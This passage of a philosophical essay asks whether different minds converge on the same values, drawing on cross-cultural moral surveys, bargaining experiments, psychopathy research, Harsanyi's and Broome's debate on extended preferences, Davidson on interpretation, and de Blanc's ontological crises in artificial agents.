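| Moral | Hand coding, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, 196 others |
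|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Bravery (with generosity, in the word counts) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |

The figures give the share of societies in which each method detected the moral. The low figures in the hand-coded column do not mean that most societies reject fairness. Ethnographers may not have written about it, and Curry and colleagues counted only the division of a disputed resource, not ordinary sharing. The differences between the columns are more worrying, because the word count produced many false positives. For family values, it identified 110 paragraphs correctly and 469 wrongly. Alfano and colleagues accept that the method overestimates, but argue that it probably does so about equally everywhere,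 so that the 196 additional societies resemble the first 60. That seems reasonable, but relying on this assumption makes the larger study weaker evidence than its size suggests.

Their spot checks also found passages that a word count could easily misread. One ethnographer reports that the !Kung of southern Africa place no value on fighting, have no ideal of brave masculinity, and admire healers. Another writes that Pashtun children are encouraged to steal from other houses and from each other. Alfano and colleagues suggest that morals compete in such cases, as when daring outweighs respect for property. This explanation fits the admiration for clever thieves better than it fits the !Kung, who reportedly do not admire fighters at all.

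Even if all seven morals are universal, societies agree on them only in broad terms. Nearly every society approves of respecting property, but Curry and colleagues found that societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own one another. Their method recorded only whether a moral was present, so it would have counted both employers with a nephew as approving of family and fairness. It could not show how strongly people held a moral or which they put first when two conflicted. The researchers had the impression that societies ranked the morals differently. Some put family before the group, and others did the reverse. Some treated revenge as an overwhelming duty, while others considered the peace of the group more important.

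The seven morals also leave out much of what people care about. Bloom mentions sex, the treatment of the dead, and unprovoked violence, and he thinks a theory of cooperation explains none of them well. People can also approve of something without wanting it for its own sake, as a herder might support property rights only because they protect his cattle.

### Common patterns in different strengths

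Studies that measure how much people care, not just whether they do, find more variety. The best known are the bargaining experiments that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran in 15 small-scale societies and reported in 2001 and 2005. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, often worth a day's wages or more, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

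People did not behave quite like that in any society, but their average offers ranged from about 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to about 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Equal division is a common rule across cultures, and Curry and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence of it, but the Machiguenga average was far from equal.

Offers are hard to interpret, since a generous proposer may only be afraid of a refusal. Refusals are better evidence of what a player values, because a player who refuses gives up money. The Machiguenga almost never refused low offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, people sometimes refused offers of more than half. The researchers attribute this to the obligation that accepting a large gift creates there. Perhaps an American who accepts 60% and a Gnau who refuses it both dislike being in debt, but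 only the Gnau believes that accepting would put him in debt.

Henrich and his colleagues found that offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where their livelihoods depended more on cooperation. Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, found a related pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Stories gave more prominence to trust, guilt, shame and moral values that apply to everyone where communities traded with each other and used money. He offers only tentative evidence that markets caused the difference. If they did, similar people came to value different things because they lived differently, as Tooby and Cosmides' distinction would lead us to expect.

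Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses in ten languages to three moral dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one life to save several. The order of acceptability was the same across the countries. For example, diverting a runaway trolley with a switch was more acceptable than pushing a man in front of it. But the countries differed substantially in how acceptable people found each sacrifice, so two countries with the same ranking could still pass opposite laws about any one of the cases.

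### People who know the rules and care less about them

Differences of degree are greatest where part of the psychology people share seems to work poorly, as in psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include a lack of empathy and remorse, and persistent antisocial behaviour. If psychopaths know that hurting people is wrong and do not mind, they differ from others in what they value, whereas they would differ in understanding if they could not tell that it is wrong.

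Psychologists have tested whether psychopaths distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, using a task first designed for children. *Psychopaths and blame*, a philosophical paper on whether psychopaths deserve blame, reports that children make this distinction by the age of three, based on whether an authority could change the rule. They think talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but pulling hair is wrong even with the teacher's permission. The psychologist James Blair gave the task to a small sample of psychopaths in the 1990s and found that they did not reliably draw the distinction. A common explanation is that psychopaths lack empathy, so they don't see a victim's suffering as a reason that no authority can cancel.

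But Blair's psychopaths treated talking in class like hitting, rather than the reverse. They tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, whatever an authority said. A prisoner who wanted to make a good impression might answer the same way. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl therefore used a forced-choice version of the task in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), which made that strategy harder. Among the 109 incarcerated offenders they tested, total psychopathy scores did not predict how well an offender distinguished the two kinds of rule. Some individual components of psychopathy did, so the finding does not fully settle the question.

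The task may also be a poor measure of moral understanding. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues found that ordinary adults tended to judge a harmful act less severely if it had happened far away or long ago, or if an authority had approved it. On this evidence, ordinary adults do not treat moral rules as wholly independent of authority either.

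Other studies look more directly at what psychopaths value. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, asked 222 male offenders how strongly they supported moral principles such as preventing harm, fairness and loyalty, and found weaker support for core moral values among the more psychopathic. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) reports a narrower difference. People with high and low psychopathy scores judged physical harm alike, but high scorers saw no moral difference between threatening someone and doing something neutral. High scorers, then, would not treat the fact that an act frightens someone as a reason against it.

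*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some American participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with higher psychopathy scores differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. All these studies concern a disorder, so they are weak evidence of how much most people disagree. But they give some evidence that a person can know roughly what others count as wrong and care about it much less than most people do.

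### Whether disagreement would survive the facts

Defenders of convergence can accept nearly all of this. Their claim is about what people would want under idealised conditions, such as being fully informed, and nobody in these studies was fully informed. The American philosophers Richard Boyd and David Brink have argued that a great deal of moral disagreement comes from mistakes about nonmoral facts, or from people's partiality to whatever benefits them. To answer them, opponents of convergence have to find a disagreement that neither explains.

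Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, looked for one among the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he reported that Hopi children caught birds, tied strings to them and played with them roughly, often until the birds died, and that adults did not object. He tried to find a belief that would explain this, such as that animals feel no pain or are compensated in an afterlife, but found none. If anything, the Hopi regarded animals as closer to human beings than most white Americans did. He cautiously concluded that the difference was probably one of basic attitude.

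The Hopi were also among Curry and colleagues' 60 societies. None of the seven morals concerns animals, so this disagreement would not appear in the results even if a society approved of all seven.

Brandt's case, like any of its kind, depends on showing that two groups agree about all the relevant facts. This is very hard to show because, as the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has objected, a visitor may not think to ask about the belief that matters. People may also know a fact without dwelling on it. The students who bought less meat after a class on its ethics presumably already knew that meat comes from animals. Hopi adults might also have changed their minds if they had vividly imagined what the bird was going through. Nobody tested this, so Brandt's evidence shows that the disagreement could not be explained by the factual differences he could think of, but not that it would survive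 full information.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) turned to research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on the American South for a better-documented case. Nisbett and Cohen describe it as a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult, with violence if necessary. In one experiment at the University of Michigan, an accomplice of the researchers bumped into male students and swore at them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners. In another study, employers around the country received a letter from a fictitious applicant who had killed a man for boasting of an affair with his fiancée. Southern and western employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones. The replies showed no such difference when the applicant had stolen cars instead.

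The employers' letters are better evidence of moral disagreement than the hormone levels, since a person can be furious at an insult and still think violence is wrong. Doris and Plakias argue that the usual explanations, such as factual disagreement and self-interest, do not fit this case. Northerners and southerners need not disagree about what happened in the bar, and an employer gains nothing by excusing a stranger's crime. They conclude that the disagreement looks fundamental, although they allow that more evidence could change that conclusion.

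A defender of convergence can still plausibly reply that northerners and southerners may share final preferences and differ only in their circumstances, beliefs or habits. Nisbett and Cohen trace the culture of honour to herding, where a man who lets an insult pass may soon lose his animals. If backing down does invite attack, a northerner who moved to a herding region might come to approve of fighting back without changing any final preference. The southern employers did not live among herders, so their sympathy cannot rest on that danger. But it might rest on a belief that the danger persists, or on a habit they would give up if they learned where it came from. They might also learn all this and still think that a man should defend his honour, in which case honour has become one of their ideals. We can't tell which from the experiments, because nobody gave the employers the history and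 asked them again.

### A man who does not want to feel love

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has written that he does not feel companionate love, the deep sense of connection that many people feel towards a partner. When readers asked whether he would choose to feel it if he could, he answered in *But You’d Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?* (November 2025) that he would not. He would regard a button that made him feel it much as he regards a syringe of heroin. It might be interesting to try once, he wrote, but people who acquire a powerful new source of satisfaction often abandon what they cared about before.

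Wentworth thinks love draws most people away from ambition because finding it is easier than, say, building a company or advancing a field of research, though he calls this speculative. He had also noticed friends who seemed happy in relationships that looked bad to him, and he did not want to start liking such relationships himself. He does not think other people should give up love, and he is glad when they get what they value. He objects to people who insist that everybody must, deep down, want the same things they do.

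This is one person's report, and the cause it gives is a guess. Wentworth believes that his receptors for oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, are probably dysfunctional. If so, his case fits the argument for a common human psychology quite well, since Yudkowsky allows that a single mutation can disable a complex adaptation. But Wentworth may lack the feeling for some other reason, or have it without recognising it, and we cannot tell from the essay which is true.

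Several readers thought that Wentworth had misjudged his own interests. One argued that the rest of his brain had evolved to work with a functioning receptor, so he would probably benefit from having one. Another suspected that his other values depend on love in ways he has not noticed. A third said that he had described love at its worst and rejected that version of it, like someone who refuses a pill that would make him enjoy exercise because some athletes injure themselves.

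Others offered Wentworth reasons of a kind he could accept. Two people who each know that the other loves them can trust each other and cooperate more easily, so he might want to feel love for the sake of things he already values. Another reader suggested that organisations whose members care about one another may achieve more. These arguments could give him an instrumental preference for love, but they would not show that he already had a final one.

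In a reply that appears to be Wei Dai's, the writer says that even if all minds converge on some goods, companionate love is not a leading candidate, because it seems too specific to humans, and to only some of them. The writer considers pleasant experience a better candidate, but is very uncertain.

Gibbard's distinction helps show where Wentworth and his readers disagree. They can agree that a person who feels love has reason to seek it, and Wentworth warns that switching the feeling off would leave such a person depressed. In Smith's terms, they may share that conditional preference. They differ over whether to become someone who feels love. Wentworth's attachment to his ambitions works like an ideal here, because he wants to live by them even in a future where he would have stopped caring about them.

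A defender of convergence could fairly object that Wentworth lacks full information, since he has never felt what he is turning down and idealisation requires vivid imagination. But if he pressed the button to find out, and then reported that love was worth having, he would be judging with the values the button had given him, and someone who has just tried heroin may be equally sure that heroin is worth having.

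## Whether the same nature implies the same underlying preferences

Something presumably made Wentworth differ from his readers, whether a faulty receptor or an unusual history. Some economists think such differences are superficial. They argue that if the same psychological laws govern all human beings, people rank things differently only because different causes have acted on them. Once we count those causes as part of what people are ranking, everyone must rank alike. If this is right, the common psychology that Tooby and Cosmides describe would imply a common set of preferences.

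### Preferences about being someone else

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains why economists wanted such an argument. Many of them accept ordinalism, which holds that one alternative is better for a person than another if and only if she prefers it, and that we can learn how well off anyone is only from preferences. This makes it hard to compare how well off different people are. We can rank the lives Queen Victoria might have led by her preferences, and the lives Spartacus might have led by his, but we can't tell from either ranking which of them was better off.

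An extended preference is a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another situation. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) give the example of John, who would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. If everyone had the same extended preferences, it seems that economists could use them to compare any two lives.

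Greaves and Lederman argue that Makena can prefer being herself eating meat to being Laurence eating fish, though it may seem unclear what she is ranking, since she knows she could not have been Laurence. They say her preference has self-regarding content, like the wish "that I get the larger slice". She is ranking places in the world that she might occupy, not wishing for a world in which she and Laurence are one person. She can also prefer what she knows she can't have, just as a patient who knows she will stay ill can still prefer to be cured.

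In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014), Matthew Adler, who works on law and welfare economics, proposes instead that to "prefer" Makena's life to Laurence's is to judge that Makena is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that a judgement is a belief, so it cannot help anyone who hopes to explain well-being by preferences alone. Adler's reading would also make agreement less interesting for value convergence, because people can agree about who is better off and still have different final preferences.

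### The argument from causes

According to Broome, the economist John Harsanyi spelled out the argument in most detail, in 1977. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had already put it briefly in a book of 1971, which appeared in English as *Justice and Equity* (1997). Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Every preference has causes, such as upbringing, education and bodily constitution.
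2. The same psychological laws govern everyone, so if exactly the same causes had acted on two people, they would have the same preferences.
3. If two people rank situations differently, then, different causes must have acted on them.
4. We can make those causes part of what the two people are ranking. Write each option as a pair (x, r), where x is a situation and r is the full set of causes that shape the preferences of whoever is in it.
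5. Once r includes every cause, nothing is left outside the options to make people differ.
6. Everyone therefore ranks the pairs in the same way.

Kolm calls this shared ranking a fundamental preference.

Greaves and Lederman test the argument on two people with opposite tastes in careers. Olga values understanding more than money and would rather be an academic than a banker. Neil would rather be a banker. Harsanyi would say that this doesn't fully describe their options, because Neil may be picturing the academic life with a banker's tastes when he turns it down. Harsanyi would instead ask him to compare two packages: an academic's life together with the upbringing that made Olga love learning, and a banker's life together with the upbringing that made Neil love money. Harsanyi claims that Olga and Neil will both prefer the same package.

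The idea that people share the same underlying preferences has some appeal. Someone who hates oysters can admit that eating oysters and loving them would be better than eating a dull sandwich and putting up with it. The economist Kenneth Arrow similarly suggested that if we list the ability to enjoy wine among a person's goods, along with the wine itself, everyone should value the complete list in the same way.

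### Why the causes still make people differ

Broome's objection is to the fifth step. Describing a cause as part of an option does not stop it from influencing the person who ranks the options. Neil can imagine having had Olga's upbringing, but it is his own upbringing that determines what he thinks of hers. We therefore need two lists of causes: r, which belongs to the option, and c, which actually shaped the person doing the ranking. The laws of psychology then give a single function for everyone:

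U(x, r; c).

The semicolon separates what a person is ranking from what makes her rank it as she does. Although the function is the same for everyone, it contains a different ranking for each value of c. Suppose the laws give these numbers, where a higher number means that the person likes the option more:

| Option (x, r) | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Academic life, Olga's causes | 9 | 4 |
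| Academic life, Neil's causes | 6 | 2 |
| Banking life, Olga's causes | 2 | 6 |
| Banking life, Neil's causes | 4 | 9 |

Olga prefers an academic life with her own history to a banking life with Neil's, and Neil prefers the reverse. Both have considered each life together with its history, and the same laws govern both people. The laws guarantee only that anyone with Olga's history would rank the options as she does.

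Broome uses himself as an example. He would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics than a financial adviser with an adviser's. He prefers the academic life because he values knowledge now, though he accepts that he would not value it in the same way if he were an adviser. In Gibbard's terms, his love of knowledge is an ideal, whereas a liking for oysters is a taste. The oyster example may have made the argument look stronger than it is.

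None of this means that people have no preferences about the causes of their preferences. Most people care what education they received, for instance. Broome's point is that a cause which is also an object of preference plays two different roles, and that a formula can record one without recording the other. Suppose people care more about comfort and less about excitement as they age, so that at age t their preferences fit the formula

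(t/100) × log(comfort) + (1 − t/100) × log(excitement).

For someone with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, this comes to about 3.85 at age 40 and 4.01 at age 80. The increase doesn't show that people like getting older, because the formula describes only how age affects preferences between comfort and excitement. Dividing it by t/100 leaves those preferences unchanged at every age, but the figures become 9.63 and 5.02, which fall with age instead of rising.

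The same mistake is easy to make with Olga and Neil. The numbers in each column only show an order, so they can't be compared between columns. But because r and c list the same kinds of thing, someone might merge them and score each life by the ranking of the person who leads it. Olga and Neil each give their own life 9, so the two lives would seem equally good. If we double all of Neil's numbers, his preferences are unchanged, but his life now scores 18 to Olga's 9. If we halve them instead, his life scores only 4.5. The merged score therefore doesn't represent anyone's preferences, and Broome notes that everybody might even prefer the life with the lower score.

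A single person's extended preferences can also change. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve points out that someone may change her mind about which preferences would benefit her. If Neil left banking and came to love scholarship, he might rank the packages as Olga does, and his younger self would have disagreed with him.

### If only happiness counted

In a foreword to the English translation, Kolm accepts that Broome's criticism is largely valid but thinks it does not apply to his own view. He says he was concerned with the causes of happiness, not of preference orderings. How happy people are depends on their situation and on their capacity to be happy in it, and the pair (x, r) can include both. Kolm thinks it would be insane to deny that we can sometimes compare the resulting levels of happiness. Nobody needs more information to know that a prisoner in Auschwitz in 1943 was less happy than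 someone surfing at Malibu.

If the numbers in the table measured happiness on a common scale, we could not double Neil's at will, and it would make sense to compare his 9 with Olga's. Kolm's reply therefore justifies comparing people's happiness, at least in clear cases. But it does not show that people share preferences, since Olga and Neil could agree about which of them is happier and each still prefer their own life. To connect the two, Kolm assumes that people prefer what makes them happier, and he allows that this could be either a psychological hypothesis or a definition. The hypothesis seems false of Wentworth, who did not want his friends' apparently happy relationships, and the definition would make the agreement trivial.

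Kolm also suspects that extended preferences that differ between people are inconsistent in some way. Suppose Ann would rather be Bob than Carol, but Bob would rather be Carol. If Ann became Bob, she would then want to be Carol. Kolm suggests that people who noticed this might feel uncomfortable enough to revise their preferences. Perhaps some would, but people with ideals already know that they might want something else if they changed.

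Broome finds another argument in Harsanyi's text, interwoven with the one about causes. If Neil took on all of Olga's characteristics, nothing of his own personality would remain, so her life would be exactly as good for him as it is for her. The same is true of anyone else who might take her place. The question of which life is better therefore has a single answer, and if people prefer what would be better for them, they must all have the same extended preferences.

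Broome accepts all of this except the last step. Neil's preference can hardly make it true that Olga's life is worse for her than his is for him. One might reply that rational, well-informed people prefer what is better, and Harsanyi and Arrow both accept that their conclusion holds only for such people. Broome doubts that it holds even for them. He thinks that life contains different sorts of goods, and that no objective scale fixes how much luxury would make up for a given loss of knowledge. If so, Olga and Neil can weigh these goods differently without either being mistaken. He suspects that his opponents assume there is only one good, such as happiness, in which case people who knew all the facts and always preferred the better life would agree.

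Broome accepts that we can compare how well off people are. He concludes that these comparisons must rest on something other than preferences, and that ordinalism is therefore false. He argues for this again in *Extended preferences* (1998).

### What rational people would have to agree on

Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that people's extended preferences can differ, even when everyone is informed and consistent. They then consider a weaker claim, the Principle of Acceptance, which requires only that everyone accept each person's ranking of the lives that person might lead. Olga could still prefer her own life to Neil's, but she would have to agree that banking would be better if she were Neil. This is close to Smith's conditional agreement about the wine bar.

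Anyone who wants to explain well-being by extended preferences needs something like the Principle of Acceptance, which rules out cases like the following. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer policy W to policy Z for themselves, but everyone would rather be Olga under Z than Neil under W, and rather be Neil under Z than Olga under W. If we respect all these preferences, Olga under W is better off than Olga under Z, who is better off than Neil under W, who is better off than Neil under Z, who is better off than Olga under W. This is a circle, so the four lives can't be ranked consistently.

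But informed and consistent people may not satisfy the principle. Olga might have so little regard for a banker's preferences that she would want them frustrated even if they were her own. This is her position in the table, where she gives 6 to an academic life with Neil's causes and only 4 to a banking life with them. The problem again comes from ideals, because if Olga's love of learning were only a taste, she would have no reason to want it satisfied in a life where she lacked it.

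One could try to secure agreement by requiring more of ideally rational people: perhaps they would know which lives are better and never prefer a worse life to a better one. Given that what Neil prefers for himself is better for him, the Principle of Acceptance then follows. But if ideally rational people can still disagree about other comparisons, one person's life can be better than another's only if no ideally rational person prefers the second life. In a population the size of a country, someone almost always will. A single person with an informed preference against being educated would prevent us from saying that an educated person is better off than someone whose life is otherwise the same.

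A stronger condition is that ideal preferences exactly match the facts about which lives are better. Everyone's ideal preferences are then the same, but the explanation is circular, because preferences are rational if they match what is better, and a life is better if rational people prefer it. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, while counting people as rational only if they believe the truths of mathematics. Sobel warned against a similar move, guaranteeing convergence by definition.

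They conclude that those who explain well-being by preferences should compare people by something other than extended preferences, perhaps by how strongly people desire things. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman show that combining different people's extended preferences into one ranking also runs into a problem related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, according to which no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They recommend giving up the condition that the combined ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two.

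### When the psychological laws differ

Even without Broome's objection, the argument from causes would apply only to minds governed by the same psychological laws. That is a fair assumption about human beings if they share the same basic machinery. But a Martian child brought up exactly as Olga was, with the same parents, school and books, might turn experience into likings in some other way and grow up wanting to be neither an academic nor a banker. The function that describes human beings would then not describe the Martian.

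Harsanyi could answer that the list of causes was incomplete. The Martian's architecture, meaning its drives, sources of reward and ways of learning, also shapes its preferences, so it belongs in r. Any two creatures with the same architecture and history would then have the same preferences, and one function would again cover every mind, although the laws behind it might be laws of physics rather than psychology. This restores the second step of the argument, but it does not bring Olga and the Martian closer to agreement. Olga can consider the life of a contented Martian, including its drives, but she and the Martian will each still rank the other's life as their own kind would.

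We also learn very little from the single function once r contains a mind's whole architecture. It guarantees only that two minds with the same construction and history will want the same things, which would be true even if every kind of mind wanted something different. Kolm wrote that the fewer causes we have to move into the options before everyone in a human society agrees, the more we learn about that society from the agreement. For humanity as a whole, he wrote, the agreement captures "human nature". If we also move the architecture of the human mind into r, human nature is no longer part of what people are supposed to share.

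Kolm's observation suggests asking how much has to go into r before two minds agree. Two people have a great deal in common if they would agree once the options specified whether they liked oysters. They have less in common if the options would have to specify their whole upbringings, and they might have almost nothing in common if the options would have to specify their nervous systems. But we would have to see how they rank the options to find out how much detail they need, because Broome's objection shows that even a complete list of causes may not produce agreement.

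Comparing happiness instead of preferences does not extend the argument much further. Kolm's comparisons require creatures that can be happy or suffer, and an agent might rank outcomes without being able to do either. Even when both creatures have feelings, some comparisons may have no answer. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a model that ranks "psychophysical states" but leaves some pairs unranked. With such a model, we could say that the prisoner was worse off than the surfer without saying whether Olga is better off than a contented Martian. Even if we could say that the Martian was better off, Olga might not want its life.

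## Whether one kind of mind can understand what another values

Olga could not decide whether she wanted a contented Martian's life without some idea of what the Martian enjoys. Sharing a preference also requires understanding, because a mind cannot want something it cannot represent.

"Understanding what someone values" can mean predicting their choices, grasping what they are looking for, or wanting the same things. A wine merchant who had never had a sense of smell could use his sales records to predict which bottles a regular customer would buy. He might also grasp what she was looking for, but he probably wouldn't want such wines himself.

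The American philosopher Donald Davidson suggests a way to distinguish understanding what someone values from predicting what they will do. In his posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004), he says that having a concept requires more than reacting differently to the things that fall under it. One must also classify things while aware that one may be making a mistake. If a misleading label will fool a customer into buying a wine she won't like, a merchant who only extrapolates from his records may correctly predict the purchase, but to see that she is making a mistake, he needs to understand what she wants.

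Being moved by a value is also separate from understanding it. Davidson describes research in which people with a badly damaged amygdala noticed a sudden loud noise but did not show the usual emotional reaction to it. People with a damaged hippocampus reacted normally but did not record what had caused the reaction. A noise is much simpler than a value, but psychopathic offenders who can tell moral rules from conventional ones, yet care less about them, seem to show a similar separation.

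### Davidson's case for shared values

Predicting another mind's choices requires the least in common with it. Davidson gives the example of a climber who wants to see into the next valley. One mountain is easy to climb but may not give her the view, and a harder one certainly will. Suppose the easy climb is worth 1 to her with a view and 0 without one, and the hard climb is worth 0.5. She will choose the easy mountain only if she thinks the chance of a view is more than half, so an observer who knows these values can learn something about her beliefs from her choice. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how an observer could work out both beliefs and values from enough choices, and then predict further choices.

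Ramsey's method assumes that the observer already knows what the options mean to the agent. If a Martian always takes the left-hand tunnel, we can predict its next choice without knowing whether it wants warmth, safety or the company of its ancestors. Davidson calls this assumption a fatal drawback for his purpose, which is to explain how we find out what a preference is about.

His solution is to interpret a speaker's words, beliefs and desires together. The interpreter starts by knowing only which sentences the speaker would prefer to be true, not what they mean. Patterns in these preferences reveal the logical words. For example, if the speaker accepts a compound sentence exactly when she accepts both its parts, the word joining them probably means "and". The interpreter then looks at what causes the speaker to accept a sentence. If she accepts it in a downpour, and is less sure of it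 when she cannot see well, it probably means that it is raining. Once the interpreter knows what the sentences mean, he also knows what the speaker believes and wants.

The interpreter relies on his own standards at every step. He counts the speaker as reasoning well if she reasons as he would, and assumes that the same circumstances cause similar beliefs in both of them. Davidson thinks desires work the same way, since the interpreter can identify what someone wants only by supposing that similar things produce similar wants in himself. Davidson concludes that creatures with thoughts "necessarily share their leading values with us." In his view, if we could not understand a creature in terms of our own beliefs and values even in principle, it would not have what we mean by thoughts, so a mind with wholly foreign values would be impossible.

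Davidson also expects people to agree on their basic values if they know all the non-evaluative facts and fully understand one another. He takes a seemingly inexplicable difference in values as a sign that we have misinterpreted someone.

For one mind to understand what another values, Davidson requires only enough agreement in values to make their differences meaningful. Rawling, in an introduction to Davidson's ideas, asks which beliefs an interpreter must treat as true, and in what proportion. He also asks whether rationality requires more than some skill in logic and a few basic constraints on preferences, and adds that many interpretations may fit the same behaviour.

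Much of this agreement could be about how to reason and how to achieve goals. An interpreter expects someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C, but agents with opposite final preferences can all meet that condition. Suppose a Martian shares our logic and most of our beliefs about rock, and prefers sharp tools to blunt ones, but wants only one thing for its own sake, which is to dig as many tunnels as possible. If we watched it test the ground, repair its drill and argue with other Martians about the best route, we would understand what it was doing without sharing its final preference.

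Davidson could sensibly reply that we should first suspect a mistake, since the tunnels may be shelters or tombs. His example of a failed interpreter is Charles Darwin, who took the language of the natives of Patagonia for a series of grunts. Thomas Bridges, a missionary, later found that it had a complex structure and a large vocabulary. But if the Martian kept digging when it had shelter, had no dead to bury, and told us in fluent English that it simply liked tunnels, the evidence would favour believing it. Davidson accepts that other considerations often override the presumption of similar wants. His argument therefore makes it hard to see how we could attribute preferences to a mind we had nothing in common with, but it allows for a mind that shares none of our final preferences.

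Interpretation does not require sympathy either. Davidson distinguishes his method from the moral advice to view other people's attitudes generously, which we can follow only after we have largely worked out what they believe and want. He also rejects the idea, central to Harsanyi's argument, that an interpreter should ask what he would prefer if he were in another person's place and had that person's preferences. Davidson finds this question unintelligible because "what I would prefer if I were you" could mean either what I now prefer or what you now prefer.

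### Seeing the point of a concept

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), the philosopher John McDowell gives a different reason to think that outsiders may fail to understand. He considers a community that uses a concept to express admiration for certain actions. Those actions may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without using the concept or one like it. It can be kind, for example, to tell someone the truth, to keep quiet, to visit or to stay away. An outsider with a long list of actions that people have called kind might still be unable to tell whether a new one belongs on it. To tell, she would have to see why people admire the actions on the list.

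McDowell thinks she must at least try to make sense of the admiration from the community's point of view. This takes more than memorising a list, but she does not have to admire them herself. In a later passage that Davidson quotes, McDowell makes the stronger claim that evaluative attitudes are like colour experience in being "unintelligible except as modifications of a sensibility like ours". This might mean that a Martian could not understand them at all. Davidson thinks the comparison with colour misleads McDowell, since things would be red even if nobody could see them as red.

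*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, is a reply to McDowell's earlier argument. They argue that we learn a word like "kind" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new ones, so our brains must have picked up some pattern in the cases, even if nobody can state it. It is hard to see why an outsider could not pick it up too. McDowell's defenders can say that what unites the cases is how human beings respond to them. A Martian would then need an accurate model of human responses, but it could have one without responding that way itself.

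Even if such a Martian only predicts what people say, it might still pass Davidson's test, which requires it to know when a person has called something kind by mistake. It could use its model to predict what the person would say with more information and more time to think, which is how people often try to correct such mistakes in themselves. I think sharing a concern makes the concept much easier to learn, and it may be the only practical way for creatures with limited memories to learn it, but that doesn't mean nobody else could learn it without sharing the concern.

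In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we cannot know what a bat's experience is like for the bat. Many bats perceive the world by sonar, listening for the echoes of their own cries. We can imagine hanging upside down in an attic or catching insects in our mouths, but we learn only what it would be like for us to behave as a bat does. Nagel allows that we may believe bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger, and that we may know roughly what their sonar detects, but he holds that we cannot conceive the particular character of these experiences.

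If a bat likes how a certain echo sounds, we might learn that it does and how far it will fly to hear the echo again, yet have no idea what there is to like. We could hardly share this preference, except in the limited sense of wanting to have whatever experience the bat enjoys. Nagel's gap matters much less when a preference is for something other than an experience. If a bat wants its pup to be fed, we can understand what it wants well enough to want it too.

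### When a preference refers to things that do not exist

Two minds may also lack a common description of the world. An agent's ontology is its picture of what the world contains, and a preference stated in terms of one ontology may have no obvious meaning in another. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. He describes an artificial agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its designers give it quantum physics instead, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in its new ontology at all, so the agent has to work out what it wants before it can plan anything.

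In De Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that there are five squares, so "the right-hand end" and "three steps from the left-hand end" no longer describe the same square.

De Blanc translates the goal by looking for the best match between the two models. His program searches for a way to convert positions in each model into positions in the other, so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions about how the agent will move and what it will see. In the best match from ten runs, the ends correspond to the ends, and the new middle square corresponds to the old second and third squares with a probability of about a half each. The value of a new square is then the average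 value of the old squares it corresponds to. The table also gives the results for two other possible goals.

| New square | Old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the old second square | Value if the goal was the old third square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

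An agent that wanted the right end still wants it, which agrees with de Blanc's intuition. The other two columns are more troubling. The agents that wanted the second and third squares had no preferences in common before, but both now value the middle square half as much as their favourite. They gained this small shared preference because of how the translation treats an ambiguous square.

A discovery can also reveal that two agents want different things. Suppose one agent wanted to be at the right end and another wanted to be three steps from the left end. As long as both believed there were four squares, they would rank every position the same way, and nobody could tell from their choices that their goals differed. De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc, works only for a certain class of models, and becomes impractical for large ones. It also matches the two models by what they predict,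 so it cannot distinguish these two agents.

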